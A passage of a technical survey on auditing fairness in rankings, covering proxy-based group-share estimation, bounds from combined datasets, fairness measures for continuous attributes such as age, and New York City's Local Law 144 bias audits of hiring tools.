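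PACC did worse than counting in four of the six columns, even though it estimated the group shares more accurately. The paper's explanation is that its measure of accuracy for shares gives more weight to small groups than rKL does. Noise is another possible cause, because random errors in the estimated shares inflate a divergence, as labelling only a sample does.

### Doubts about the comparison

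KDEy's lead over the 2022 corrections was significant for location and topic age but not for gender. The test may have been unfair to the corrections, because they assume the target also comes from proxy labels, in which case part of the error cancels. Jaenich and colleagues describe estimating only the shares in the prefixes and taking the target from true labels. Suppose a group has exactly its target share of 30% throughout a list, and the classifier is again wrong about a quarter of each group. Counting the predicted labels gives a share of 40%, an apparent gap of 0.10. The correction for independent errors divides this gap by 0.5 and gives 0.20, although the true gap is zero.

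The two 2022 corrections also have identical average errors, to three decimal places, for each of the three attributes, even though one should raise the measured rND and the other should lower it. This is hard to explain unless there was a mistake in the code, which the researchers wrote themselves.

The benefit of matching labelled articles to the query is also uncertain. The comparison did not include a version of KDEy that learned its correction from a random labelled sample, so the gain could come from KDEy alone. Two other results give little support to query matching. Recalculating the error rates for the 2022 corrections from query-matched articles made the corrections less accurate. And KDEy's estimates of group shares barely improved when the pool grew from 10,000 articles to 3.25 million, although the larger pool contains labelled articles that match the query much better. An auditor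 with a small budget for labels may therefore lose little accuracy by using a smaller pool.

The results may also not carry over well to rankings of people. The location of an article's subject is not a protected attribute of a person, and the text of a biography probably reveals gender more clearly than a résumé does. The smallest prefix tested was the top 50, longer than the list many recruiters read, and errors in the estimated shares tended to grow as the prefix got shorter.

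On a real hiring site, the correction pool would consist of people who chose to disclose their group. If a classifier makes different mistakes about people who disclose than about those who don't, the correction will be wrong. Jaenich and colleagues say they did not model this self-selection. Their limit of 200 articles per group changed the group shares in the labelled data but did not make the labelled members of a group systematically different from its other members.

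### Confidence intervals for group shares

Jaenich and colleagues also leave confidence intervals to future work. A simple calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how much these matter. If the classifier misclassifies a quarter of each group and the auditor knows these error rates exactly, the adjusted count has a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points for the top 1,000, 17 points for the top 100 and 54 points for the top ten, which makes the top-ten estimate useless.

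The bootstrap, one standard approach, repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the data and reports how much it varies. If the method has a systematic error, every repeated estimate shares it, so the interval can be narrow and wrong. Bayesian methods instead calculate how plausible each possible set of group shares is, given the list and the labelled data.

In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) developed the first Bayesian versions of KDEy. They measured how often 95% intervals contained the true share on 42 datasets with 2 to 100 classes. This rate differed from 95% by an average of 39 percentage points for bootstrapped counting and 7 to 8 points for Bayesian KDEy. Tuning the width of the KDEy intervals on labelled data reduced the gap to about 3 points. Intervals meant to cover all of a dataset's classes at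 once were still 13 points off after tuning.

These figures are probably optimistic for audits, because the researchers built most of the test sets so that only the class shares changed. The same paper notes that the method relies strongly on the assumption that nothing else changes.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) presents Precise Quantifier, a Bayesian method for two groups. It sorts the classifier's probabilities into bins and uses the labelled and unlabelled data together to estimate how each group is spread across them. Its intervals became narrower than those of existing methods as the classifier improved and as the labelled set grew relative to the unlabelled set.

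Igiraneza and colleagues distinguish a group's share of the sample from its share of the population the sample was drawn from. In a ranking audit, the sample share would describe the people in one list, and the population share would describe what the ranking process tends to produce. The interval for the population share is wider because it also includes the chance involved in drawing a particular list.

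Neither paper tests its intervals on a fairness metric for rankings. An auditor could draw many plausible sets of shares from a Bayesian model and calculate rKL for each set. However, the prefixes overlap, since the top 100 includes the top 50, so the model would have to estimate their shares jointly.

### Ranges from separate datasets

All these intervals depend on the classifier behaving the same way in the labelled data and in the list. An auditor who does not trust this can report every value of the metric consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, worked out how to do this for yes-or-no decisions.

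One study considers two datasets that nobody can link person by person. A lender's records contain each applicant's surname, address and loan decision, but not their race. A second source, such as the census, shows how race relates to surname and address but contains no loan decisions. The study proves that these data cannot determine the gap in approval rates between racial groups, however large the datasets are, unless surname and address perfectly predict either race or the decision.

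The data do limit the gap, however. Suppose that among applicants with a certain surname and address, 40% are Black and the lender approves 70%. The share who are both Black and approved must lie between two values:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share in both groups ≤ min(a, b)

With a = 0.40 and b = 0.70, the range is 0.10 to 0.40, so the approval rate for Black applicants in this category could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Repeating the calculation for every combination of surname and address and averaging the results gives the narrowest range that the data alone can justify. Kallus and colleagues also provide confidence intervals that cover the whole range and account for the limited size of the datasets.

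They tried the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. The ranges contained the true gaps but were wide, and all of them included zero, so the data could not show which group was favoured. The uncertainty from sample size was small by comparison, so more applications would hardly have helped.

Better proxies did help in a second case, involving 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Genetic variants that affect the right dose are also related to race. With these variants as proxies for race, the range was narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients than others.

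In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) study a similar problem, in which a bank knows its customers' savings and occupations, and the census links occupation to ethnicity. They assume every variable has two values, which leaves eight unknown probabilities and six equations. A program can therefore try 10,000 combinations of the two free values and calculate the fairness metric for each valid one.

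In 25,000 simulations, the range always contained the true difference in approval rates, but its average width was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ramineni and colleagues suggest using the average of the possible values as an estimate, since its errors averaged almost zero. That near-zero average is weak evidence for the estimate's accuracy because the simulations favoured neither group, so errors in the two directions would tend to cancel. The standard deviation of the errors, 0.15, better indicates how large the error in a single audit might be.

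A range can still be informative. In census data on income, every possible ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, the threshold below which US regulators see a possible sign of discrimination. An auditor could report that the ratio was below 0.8 without knowing its exact value.

### Ranges for exposure

Both studies apply their ranges to yes-or-no decisions, not to rankings. The same reasoning extends to exposure if the auditor knows how many women are in each category of the proxy. Women's exposure is lowest if the women in each category hold that category's lowest places in the ranking, and highest if they hold its highest. The next table applies this to the six job candidates, among whom women's true share of exposure is 0.376. The proxy might be degree subject in the second row, and degree subject together with first name in the third.

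| What the auditor knows | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the six are women | 0.355 | 0.645 |
| One woman among ranks 1, 3 and 4, and two among ranks 2, 5 and 6 | 0.355 | 0.611 |
| No women at ranks 1 and 4, one at rank 3, one at ranks 2 and 5, one at rank 6 | 0.376 | 0.450 |

Only the third range excludes one half, so only that range would establish that women get less than a proportional share. By then the auditor knows the sex of everyone except the candidates at ranks 2 and 5. The table also assumes that the auditor knows the exact number of women in each category. Outside statistics give only the expected proportion, so a real audit of a short list would need a wider range.

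The method is least useful at the top of a long list. Suppose a search engine puts 1% of the people in each proxy category on the first page. If a category is between 1% and 99% women, the people shown from it could be all women or all men. With 1,000 candidates, the page has ten names, and finding out those ten people's sex would be easier than looking for a proxy whose categories are each more than 99% one sex.

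## Age, income and other continuous attributes, 2019 to 2026

The methods described so far all assume that the population is divided into groups, even when group membership is uncertain. An auditor has to choose cut-offs to apply them to age or income. Since 2019, several researchers have proposed measures that avoid this step.

### How the cut-off changes the result

The six job candidates, ranked from first to last, are 29, 34, 31, 45, 52 and 58 years old. The table gives the older group's exposure for three cut-offs, with logarithmic position weights.

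| Cut-off | Older candidates | Share of places | Share of exposure | Shortfall | Exposure as a percentage of a proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.546 | 0.121 | 82% |
| 40 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.355 | 0.145 | 71% |
| 55 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.108 | 0.059 | 65% |

Of the three cut-offs, 55 gives the fairest result by the shortfall and the least fair by the percentage. The shortfall is small at 55 because it cannot exceed 0.167 when the group has only one member. A company that can choose both the cut-off and the formula therefore has a good deal of control over the result.

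Splitting age into groups also weakens its measured link with rank. If age and the score behind the ranking are normally distributed, splitting age at the median reduces their correlation to 80% of its true value. *smartcor* (2026) notes that this loss, called attenuation, grows as the number of categories falls. In its simulations with five categories, moderate to strong correlations came out about 0.05 too low. But fine bins make it hard to reach statistical significance, as Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*.

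Another option is to let the data choose the cut-off. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, look for the groups whose outcomes differ most, because default groups can hide discrimination against people in part of the range. With two groups, their method maximises this quantity:

π(1 − π) × (gap in average outcome)²

Here π is the share of people in one group, so the formula favours large gaps between groups of similar size. The researchers used it on skin tone in face-analysis software, and the groups it found for a given model were stable across two image collections. With position weight as the outcome, it would split the six candidates at 30, putting the top-ranked 29-year-old alone in one group. A method that searches for the largest gap will find one even in a randomly ordered list, so an auditor should choose the cut-off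 on one set of lists and measure the gap on another.

### Comparing people in pairs

Pairwise parity needs groups only to decide which pairs to count. Narasimhan and colleagues saw that the order of the attribute can do this job instead. Their main measure compares two accuracies:

A> = P(the better-qualified person ranks higher | that person is older)

A< = P(the better-qualified person ranks higher | that person is younger)

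The ranking is fair if the two accuracies are equal. This standard is based on merit, so the auditor needs to know who is better qualified. If the six candidates' order matches their true merit, both accuracies are 1 and the list is fair, even though it runs almost exactly from youngest to oldest. If the true order of merit were 29, 45, 31, 58, 34, 52, the list would put 10 of the 11 pairs in which the younger person is better qualified in the correct order, and none of the four in which the older person is.

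Narasimhan and colleagues used the measure to train a model that ranks US communities with high crime above those with low crime. The protected attribute was the percentage of Black residents. An ordinary model ordered 93% of pairs correctly, with a gap of 0.18 between the two accuracies. Training with a limit of 0.01 on the gap reduced it to 0.04 on new data, but the model ordered only 81% of pairs correctly. A different training method with the same limit also reached a gap of 0.04 and ordered 86% correctly.

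The paper also defines a group parity version that ignores qualifications, and says its definitions extend to continuous attributes in the same way. For age, parity then means that the older person in a random pair is as likely to rank above the younger one as below.

### Continuous Pairwise Parity

Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, turned this condition into a score, Continuous Pairwise Parity (CPP). Let C be the number of concordant pairs, in which the older person has the lower place, and D the number of discordant pairs, in which the older person has the higher place. Kendall's correlation, τ, is the difference between them as a fraction of all pairs:

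τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

CPP = 1 − |τ|

A score of 1 means the ranking is fair, and 0 means age completely determines the order. If no two people are the same age, CPP is twice the smaller of C and D, divided by the number of pairs.

The six candidates form 15 pairs. Only one pair is discordant, with the 34-year-old ranked above the 31-year-old, so C is 14, D is 1, τ is 13/15 and CPP is 0.133. The highest possible CPP for six people is 0.933, because 15 pairs cannot be split evenly between concordant and discordant. Random orders average 0.71, and only 12 of the 720 possible orders score 0.133 or less. The list is stronger evidence of a pattern by age than by sex, because a random order would rank women as badly one time in ten.

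For two groups, CPP reduces to pairwise parity. Members of the same group have equal values and count as neither concordant nor discordant, which leaves:

CPP = 1 − (2 × n₁ × n₂ / (n(n − 1))) × |2P − 1|

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and P is the share of mixed pairs in which the member of the first group ranks higher. CPP is 1 exactly when P is 1/2. For women and men among the six candidates, P is 1/9 and CPP is 0.533.

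However, a CPP for sex is not comparable with one for age, because its lowest possible value is above 0. With all three women at the bottom, CPP would still be 0.4, and for a minority of 10% in a long list it can't fall below about 0.82. *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data* (2018) warns that this version of Kendall's correlation tends to understate a relationship when there are many ties. Counting only pairs who differ on the attribute would solve the problem here. The score for sex would become 0.222, and a list with all the women last would score 0.

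### Which method came first

In 2019, Narasimhan and colleagues defined a measure of ranking fairness for continuous attributes, trained models with it and tested it. Sapiezynski and colleagues claimed the same year to cover continuous attributes, with political lean as their example. Luca Giuliani and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had addressed fair ranking with continuous attributes. Their narrower claim, to be the first to study long-term fairness with such attributes, is more plausible.

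Ferrara and colleagues incorrectly write that the 2019 pairwise definition "relies on discrete groups". The condition for a perfect CPP is in effect the parity version of that definition. They added a score for a finished ranking and an algorithm for improving it. They claim only to have the first theoretically grounded method for re-ranking a single list with a continuous attribute, and nothing in the earlier papers contradicts that.

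### Maximal correlation

Research on classifiers took a different route. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, or HGR, as a way to measure fairness "without thresholds effects". For a ranking it would be:

HGR = the largest possible correlation between f(age) and g(rank)

The functions f and g can take any shape. HGR is appealing, *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) explains, because it is zero only if the two variables are independent and one if there is a strict dependence. Ordinary correlation can be zero even when the variables are dependent. In an example from *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019), a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a correlation of zero with its own square.

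This freedom makes HGR useless for a single list unless the auditor restricts the functions. *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023) shows that if every person has a different attribute value, f can assign each person their own outcome, which gives a perfect correlation. The six candidates all have different ages, so HGR is 1 for all 720 possible orders. Working versions avoid this by smoothing the data or using neural networks for f and g, but the result then depends on settings that few readers of an audit could check. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states that there is no known accurate way to estimate HGR for continuous attributes.

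HGR also can't account for attention. Position weight is a one-to-one function of rank, so replacing rank with position weight leaves HGR unchanged, whichever attention curve the auditor assumes. As Shilova and colleagues object, the coefficient also doesn't show who is worse off.

### Generalized Disparate Impact

Giuliani and colleagues proposed Generalized Disparate Impact, or GeDI, as a more transparent alternative. The auditor chooses the shapes that count, such as a straight line or a curve with a squared term, and fits them to the data. The simplest version is the slope of a straight line, without its sign:

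GeDI = |covariance(attribute, outcome) / variance(attribute)|

With position weight as the outcome, GeDI for the six candidates is 0.0154 per year of age. Being ten years older is associated with a loss of 0.154 in position weight, or 28% of the average. For an attribute with two values, the slope equals the gap between the group averages, so GeDI for sex is 0.273, the same size as Singh and Joachims' exposure difference. Linear GeDI is therefore a natural extension of the exposure metrics, and it's easy to explain. Its value depends on the attribute's unit, so measuring age in decades instead of years multiplies it by ten.

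Versions of GeDI that fit curves are harder to defend. They add up the absolute coefficients of the attribute, its square and any higher powers, and this sum can change if the auditor moves the attribute's zero point. For example, if an outcome equals (x − 0.5)² = x² − x + 0.25, with x between 0 and 1, GeDI is 1 + 1 = 2. If the auditor first subtracts 0.5 from every x, the same outcome is the square of the shifted attribute, and GeDI is 1.

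*Long-Term Fairness Strategies in Ranking with Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Giuliani, Misino and colleagues, 2024) applied GeDI to data on students in the Canary Islands. The aim was to rank the students by mathematics score and identify those at risk of dropping out. The protected attribute was an index of economic, social and cultural status. A program adjusted the scores in each of 100 successive batches of students, using one of two methods. One divided the index into four levels and applied a penalty to each. The other multiplied each score by a smooth function of the index, without using levels.

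Across four settings, average GeDI was higher with the smooth function (0.45 to 0.71) than with the four levels (0.27 to 0.29). The comparison may be misleading because the study seems to calculate GeDI from the adjusted scores and not from positions. The four penalties must add up to 1, so the method can take 25% off everyone's score, which lowers GeDI by a quarter without changing the ranking. The study reports that its method chose fairly similar penalties for all four levels, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from reducing everyone's score. Calculating GeDI with position weight as the outcome would rule this out.

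### CPP on four data sets

Ferrara and colleagues calculated CPP for four public data sets before trying to improve it.

| Data set | Ranked by | Attribute | Size | Starting CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Predicted risk of reoffending | Age | 7,214 | 0.72 |
| German Credit | Loan amount | Age | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Law School | Admission test score | Undergraduate grades | 18,692 | 0.85 |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | Poverty rate | 1,994 | 0.56 |

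Only COMPAS is a convincing case of possible age bias. The German Credit score of 0.98 is what 1,000 people in random order would get on average. It also concerns loan size rather than creditworthiness, so it doesn't conflict with the age gap that Kuhlman and colleagues found in the same data. Undergraduate grades are not usually a protected attribute, and the fourth data set ranks places rather than people. Even the COMPAS figure is somewhat uncertain. Its risk scores run only from 1 to 10, so at least a tenth of all pairs are tied, and the way the researchers ordered tied people could move CPP by about 0.1 in either direction.

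Fair Bubble Sort, their re-ranking algorithm, swaps neighbours. If older people are ranked too low, each swap moves an older person above a younger neighbour and changes no other pair, so the difference between C and D shrinks by exactly 2. The algorithm stops when CPP reaches the level the user chose. The six candidates start with a difference of 13 and need six swaps to reach 1, the smallest possible. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no other method reaches the same CPP by reversing fewer pairs. A second version always chooses the swap with the smallest gap in score. It does not always minimise the total gap across its swaps, but in a check of all 699,282 relevant cases with up to nine items, that total never exceeded 1.46 times the minimum.

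They compared the second version with methods that use bins. DetConstSort divided the attribute into 2, 3, 5 or 10 bins. FA\*IR, which guarantees one protected group a minimum share of every prefix, split it at the median. Fair Bubble Sort reached any given CPP with less change to the original order on all four data sets, as expected, since it is designed to trade off these two quantities.

The binned methods still produced fair rankings. DetConstSort with ten bins reached a CPP of at least 0.99 on the three data sets that had room for improvement. It also kept the first ten places closer to the original ranking than Fair Bubble Sort did, by a standard measure of ranking quality on which 1 is best. On Communities and Crime, it scored 0.944 against 0.826 for the first ten places, but Fair Bubble Sort led by 0.943 to 0.753 over the first 100. The experiment shows that re-ranking with bins can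 lose more ranking quality, but it gives little reason to think that an audit with ten bins would miss a trend that CPP detects.

### The top of the list

Like pairwise parity, CPP uses no position weights. Swapping either the first two or the last two of the six candidates raises CPP from 0.133 to 0.267, although the first swap moves about twelve times as much position weight.

In the paper's own results on Communities and Crime, a variant of Fair Bubble Sort that penalizes swaps near the top more heavily raised CPP from 0.56 to 0.991, while the quality score for the first 100 places stayed at 1.000. Apart from ties, those 100 places must have been almost the same as before. A user who reads only that far would see practically no change, even though CPP now indicates near-perfect fairness.

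An auditor could weight each pair by the difference between the two people's position weights. This amounts to measuring how position weight varies with people's place in the age order. Fair Bubble Sort's proof would no longer apply, but that doesn't matter for an audit.

### The middle of the age range

CPP also detects only trends that run in one direction. Suppose the ages of eight ranked candidates, from first to last, are 44, 46, 25, 67, 62, 30, 48 and 42. The four people in their forties hold the first two places and the last two. The older person ranks higher in 14 of the 28 pairs, so CPP is 1, although an employer who reads only the first two names will see only people in their forties. In a list of 100 built the same way, with a geometric attention curve at λ = 0.1, the middle-aged half would get 93% of the attention, and CPP could still be 1.

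Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this limit and name two measures that can detect such patterns. Distance correlation tests whether people who are far apart in age are also far apart in the list. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) does much the same with similarities, and the auditor has to choose how fast similarity falls with distance. *Rényi Fair Inference* says that HSIC, unlike HGR, does not capture higher-order dependence. That is true of the simplest, linear form of HSIC but not of the Gaussian form that Ferrara and colleagues use.

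The next table, a new calculation, compares the measures on both lists.

| Measure | Six candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| CPP (1 is fair) | 0.133 | 1 |
| Linear GeDI, per ten years | 0.154 | 0.011 |
| HGR with unrestricted functions | 1 | 1 |
| Distance correlation | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Distance correlation of a typical random order | 0.63 | 0.58 |

None of them detects the problem in the second list. Linear GeDI is close to zero, HGR would be 1 for any order, and distance correlation is lower than in a typical random order. Eight people are too few to establish such a pattern.

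In a long list with the same pattern and evenly spread ages, distance correlation would be about 0.20. Random orders of 1,000 people typically score about 0.05, so the bias would be clear. But 0.20 is low for such an extreme list, because distance correlation gives much more weight to steady trends than to patterns that reverse. HGR would justifiably be 1, since the middle-aged people are exactly those at either end of the list. GeDI with a squared term would also detect the pattern if the outcome is position weight, but GeDI calculated from ranks would detect almost nothing, because the average rank here is the same for every age group.

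A simpler check is to plot average position weight against age. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* describes Generalized Demographic Parity, which summarizes such a plot as a number by comparing the average outcome at each value of the attribute with the overall average.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated several measures before and after Fair Bubble Sort raised CPP as far as possible. For each measure, zero means no dependence.

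| Data set | Spearman correlation | Distance correlation | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.62 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.300 → 0.143 |
| COMPAS | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.131 → 0.042 |
| Law School | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.032 → 0.003 |
| German Credit | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.005 → 0.005 |

They attribute the remaining dependence to CPP missing patterns that reverse direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because Spearman's correlation also measures only trends in one direction, and for Communities and Crime it is still 0.19, more than eight standard errors from zero. A more likely cause is that CPP gives every pair the same weight, however far apart its members are, so many small reversals between neighbours can offset a smaller number of pairs in which a very poor community ranks far above a rich one.

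### More than one attribute

Fair Bubble Sort handles one attribute, and extending it to several is left to future work. An auditor can still calculate CPP for each attribute in turn, but this misses unfairness to people with particular combinations of attributes, just as separate checks by sex and ethnicity do.

Mutual information is another general measure of dependence. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends a measure based on it to continuous attributes, including several at once. The extended measure was designed for classification and regression. Measures this general need a lot of data, so it would probably suit a large collection of rankings better than a single list.

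### Errors in the attribute

Auditors often have to estimate continuous attributes too, for example age from a graduation year or income from an address. CPP is stable under errors that preserve the order of the attribute, as Ferrara and colleagues note, but in a long list many people are close in age, so even small errors will change their order.

*Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) gives a formula for how many pairs stay in the right order when both the true values and the errors are normally distributed:

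share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arctan(s / e) / π

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the errors. For ages with s = 12 years and e = 6 years, about 85% of pairs keep their order. A list sorted by true age would have a CPP of 0.30 instead of 0.

The next table applies the same errors to a less extreme case, in which the ranking score has a correlation of 0.6 with age. It assumes normal distributions and errors unrelated to the score. GeDI is the change in score per 12 years of age, and both GeDI and the gap are in standard deviations of the score.

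| Measure | True ages | Estimated ages |
|---|---|---|
| CPP | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| HGR | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Distance correlation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear GeDI | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Gap between the older and younger halves | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The errors make the ranking look fairer by every measure. HGR falls as much as ordinary correlation because, as *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) notes, the two have the same size for normally distributed variables. GeDI falls the most, by 20%, because the errors increase the variance in its denominator. The errors also weaken patterns that reverse, such as the one with people in their forties, more than steady trends. They would reduce the correlation between the score and a simple U-shaped function of age by 20%, compared with 11% for a straight line. The accuracies used by Narasimhan and colleagues also become more similar, because the errors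 put some pairs in the wrong category.

An auditor who knows how large the errors are can correct for them. In this example, the reliability, or the share of variance in estimated age that comes from true age, is 0.8. Dividing the correlation by the square root of 0.8 restores it to 0.60, and dividing GeDI by 0.8 restores its error-free value. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives confidence intervals for corrected correlations that work better in small samples than the usual ones.

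The 2022 correction for two groups is unsuitable for a continuous attribute with a cut-off because it assumes that errors in group membership are unrelated to scores within each group. People placed on the wrong side of the median age are mostly those close to it, and their scores tend to be average. In this case, errors put about 15% of each half on the wrong side. The correction would divide the gap of 0.86 by 0.70 and give about 1.2, when the true gap is 0.96.

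If a program underestimates everyone's age by five years, all the measures without cut-offs stay the same, but many people fall into a different age group. CPP and HGR also give the same result for income and for its logarithm, whereas GeDI and distance correlation do not.

Errors related to rank can bias a measure in either direction. Suppose some older applicants leave early jobs off their résumés and rank higher as a result. A program that estimates age from résumés will underestimate their ages, and the list will look less fair to older applicants than it is. The same happens if the ranking system relies on estimated age. A correlation of 0.60 between the score and estimated age would then correspond to 0.54 for true age, the reverse of the case in the table. As with proxy labels, an auditor who has only the list and the estimates cannot tell which case applies.

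## Audit rules and company practice, 2021 to 2026

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Its rules specify which groups an auditor compares, how to measure a gap between them, and what to do about applicants whose group is unknown.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Final rules followed in 2023, and enforcement began that July.

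The rules list rankings among the outputs that can bring software under the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It also covers only employees up for promotion and people who have applied for a specific job, so a recruiter who searches a résumé bank for people to approach is exempt.

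### The impact ratio

For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The result for each group is then:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group

The lowest impact ratio equals the skew ratio described earlier when the prefix is the top half of the list and the target is the groups' shares of the applicants.

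The auditor makes separate comparisons between the sexes, between seven racial and ethnic categories, and between the 14 combinations of the two. The city's example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The table gives some of its figures, with the numbers of applicants scoring above the median calculated from the rates.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
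|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 50 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 34 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic men | 16 | 12 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| White men | 20 | 7 | 35.0% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 3 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

The ratio for women is (34/76) / (50/92) = 0.82. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so they would see such evidence in the comparison by combined categories but not in the one by sex. Local Law 144 sets no threshold and requires no action whatever the result, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

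The ratio of 0.33 for Asian women is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the groups are so small that, by a new calculation, the lowest of the 14 ratios would be 0.33 or less about three-quarters of the time even if scores were unrelated to sex or race. The city has set no standard for statistical significance.

The law does not require any comparison by age or disability, so the required audit does not include any of the measures for continuous attributes. An auditor may add to this minimum.

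### What the median cut-off hides

The scoring rate does not depend on the order within each half of the list. Among the six job candidates, two of the three men and one of the three women are in the top half, so women's impact ratio is 0.50. If the woman at rank 3 moves to rank 1 and the two men above her each move down one place, the ratio stays at 0.50, but women's share of exposure under logarithmic weights rises from 0.376 to 0.527.

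A ratio can also be 1 when a group is completely absent from the top of the list. Suppose 50 men hold the first 25 and the last 25 places in a list of 100, and 50 women hold the places in between. Half of each sex is above the median, so both ratios are 1, but an employer who interviews the first ten people would interview no women.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median an unrealistic threshold because employers set their own. They recommend measuring disparities at every point in the score distribution. Prefix metrics such as rND already do something similar for ranked lists.

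Another problem is that an auditor may pool data from several employers and different kinds of job, so the pooled median may differ from the median of every list a recruiter saw. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for one job and all score above the pooled median, while 20 men and 80 women apply for another and all score below it. The pooled scoring rates are 80% for men and 20% for women, a ratio of 0.25, even if neither job's ranking favours either sex. Pooling can also hide a real gap if one employer's list favours men and another's favours women.

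### Small categories and unknown groups

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and publish the category's size and scoring rate. The 2% limit applies however many people the category contains. In the city's example, a group of four makes up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor must include its ratio even though one person can change its scoring rate by 25 percentage points. With 10,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 199, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate.

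The calculation leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the auditor only has to report how many there are. The city's guidance also prohibits estimating the missing values: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." This excludes BISG and, on a plain reading, soft membership.

An employer without enough data may instead use data from other employers or "test data", for which the city has set no requirements. Test data can therefore describe invented applicants, even though the rules prohibit estimating real applicants' race with even a well-tested method. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate.

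### Missing data in the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits under the law. They found 116, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these, 83% lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half of applicants.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combined categories, not by sex alone, which supports the city's decision to require combined categories. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the official definition. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference.

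To find out how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each group, on the assumption that everyone with unknown demographics belonged to it:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

They then divided both limits by the highest reported rate. In the city's example, 15 people are of unknown sex or race. If all 15 were women, women's scoring rate could be from 34/91 to 49/91, and their impact ratio from 0.69 to 0.99. We therefore can't tell from the reported 0.82 whether women's true ratio is above 0.8.

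In the published audits that reported how many applicants were of unknown group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This figure allows for all the unknown applicants belonging to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. That assumption is probably too favourable, since whether people disclose their group often depends on which group they belong to.

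They also recommend publishing the scoring rate of people who did not disclose their group, which does not require inferring anyone's group. This would be useful, but it may not narrow the range much. If 5 of the 15 unknown people in the city's example scored above the median, women's ratio could still be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.98, depending on which of the 15 were women.

### Compliance and enforcement

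The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% of which never reached the department.

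Few employers seem to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. This does not prove that most companies break the law, because the law may not cover much of that software, and employers judge for themselves whether it covers theirs.

Enforcement may become stricter. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But the impact ratio looks likely to stay as it is for now. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no change to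 the hiring-tool rules.

According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), amendments to Illinois's human rights law have prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and require employers to give notice when they use AI.

### How LinkedIn estimates race and ethnicity

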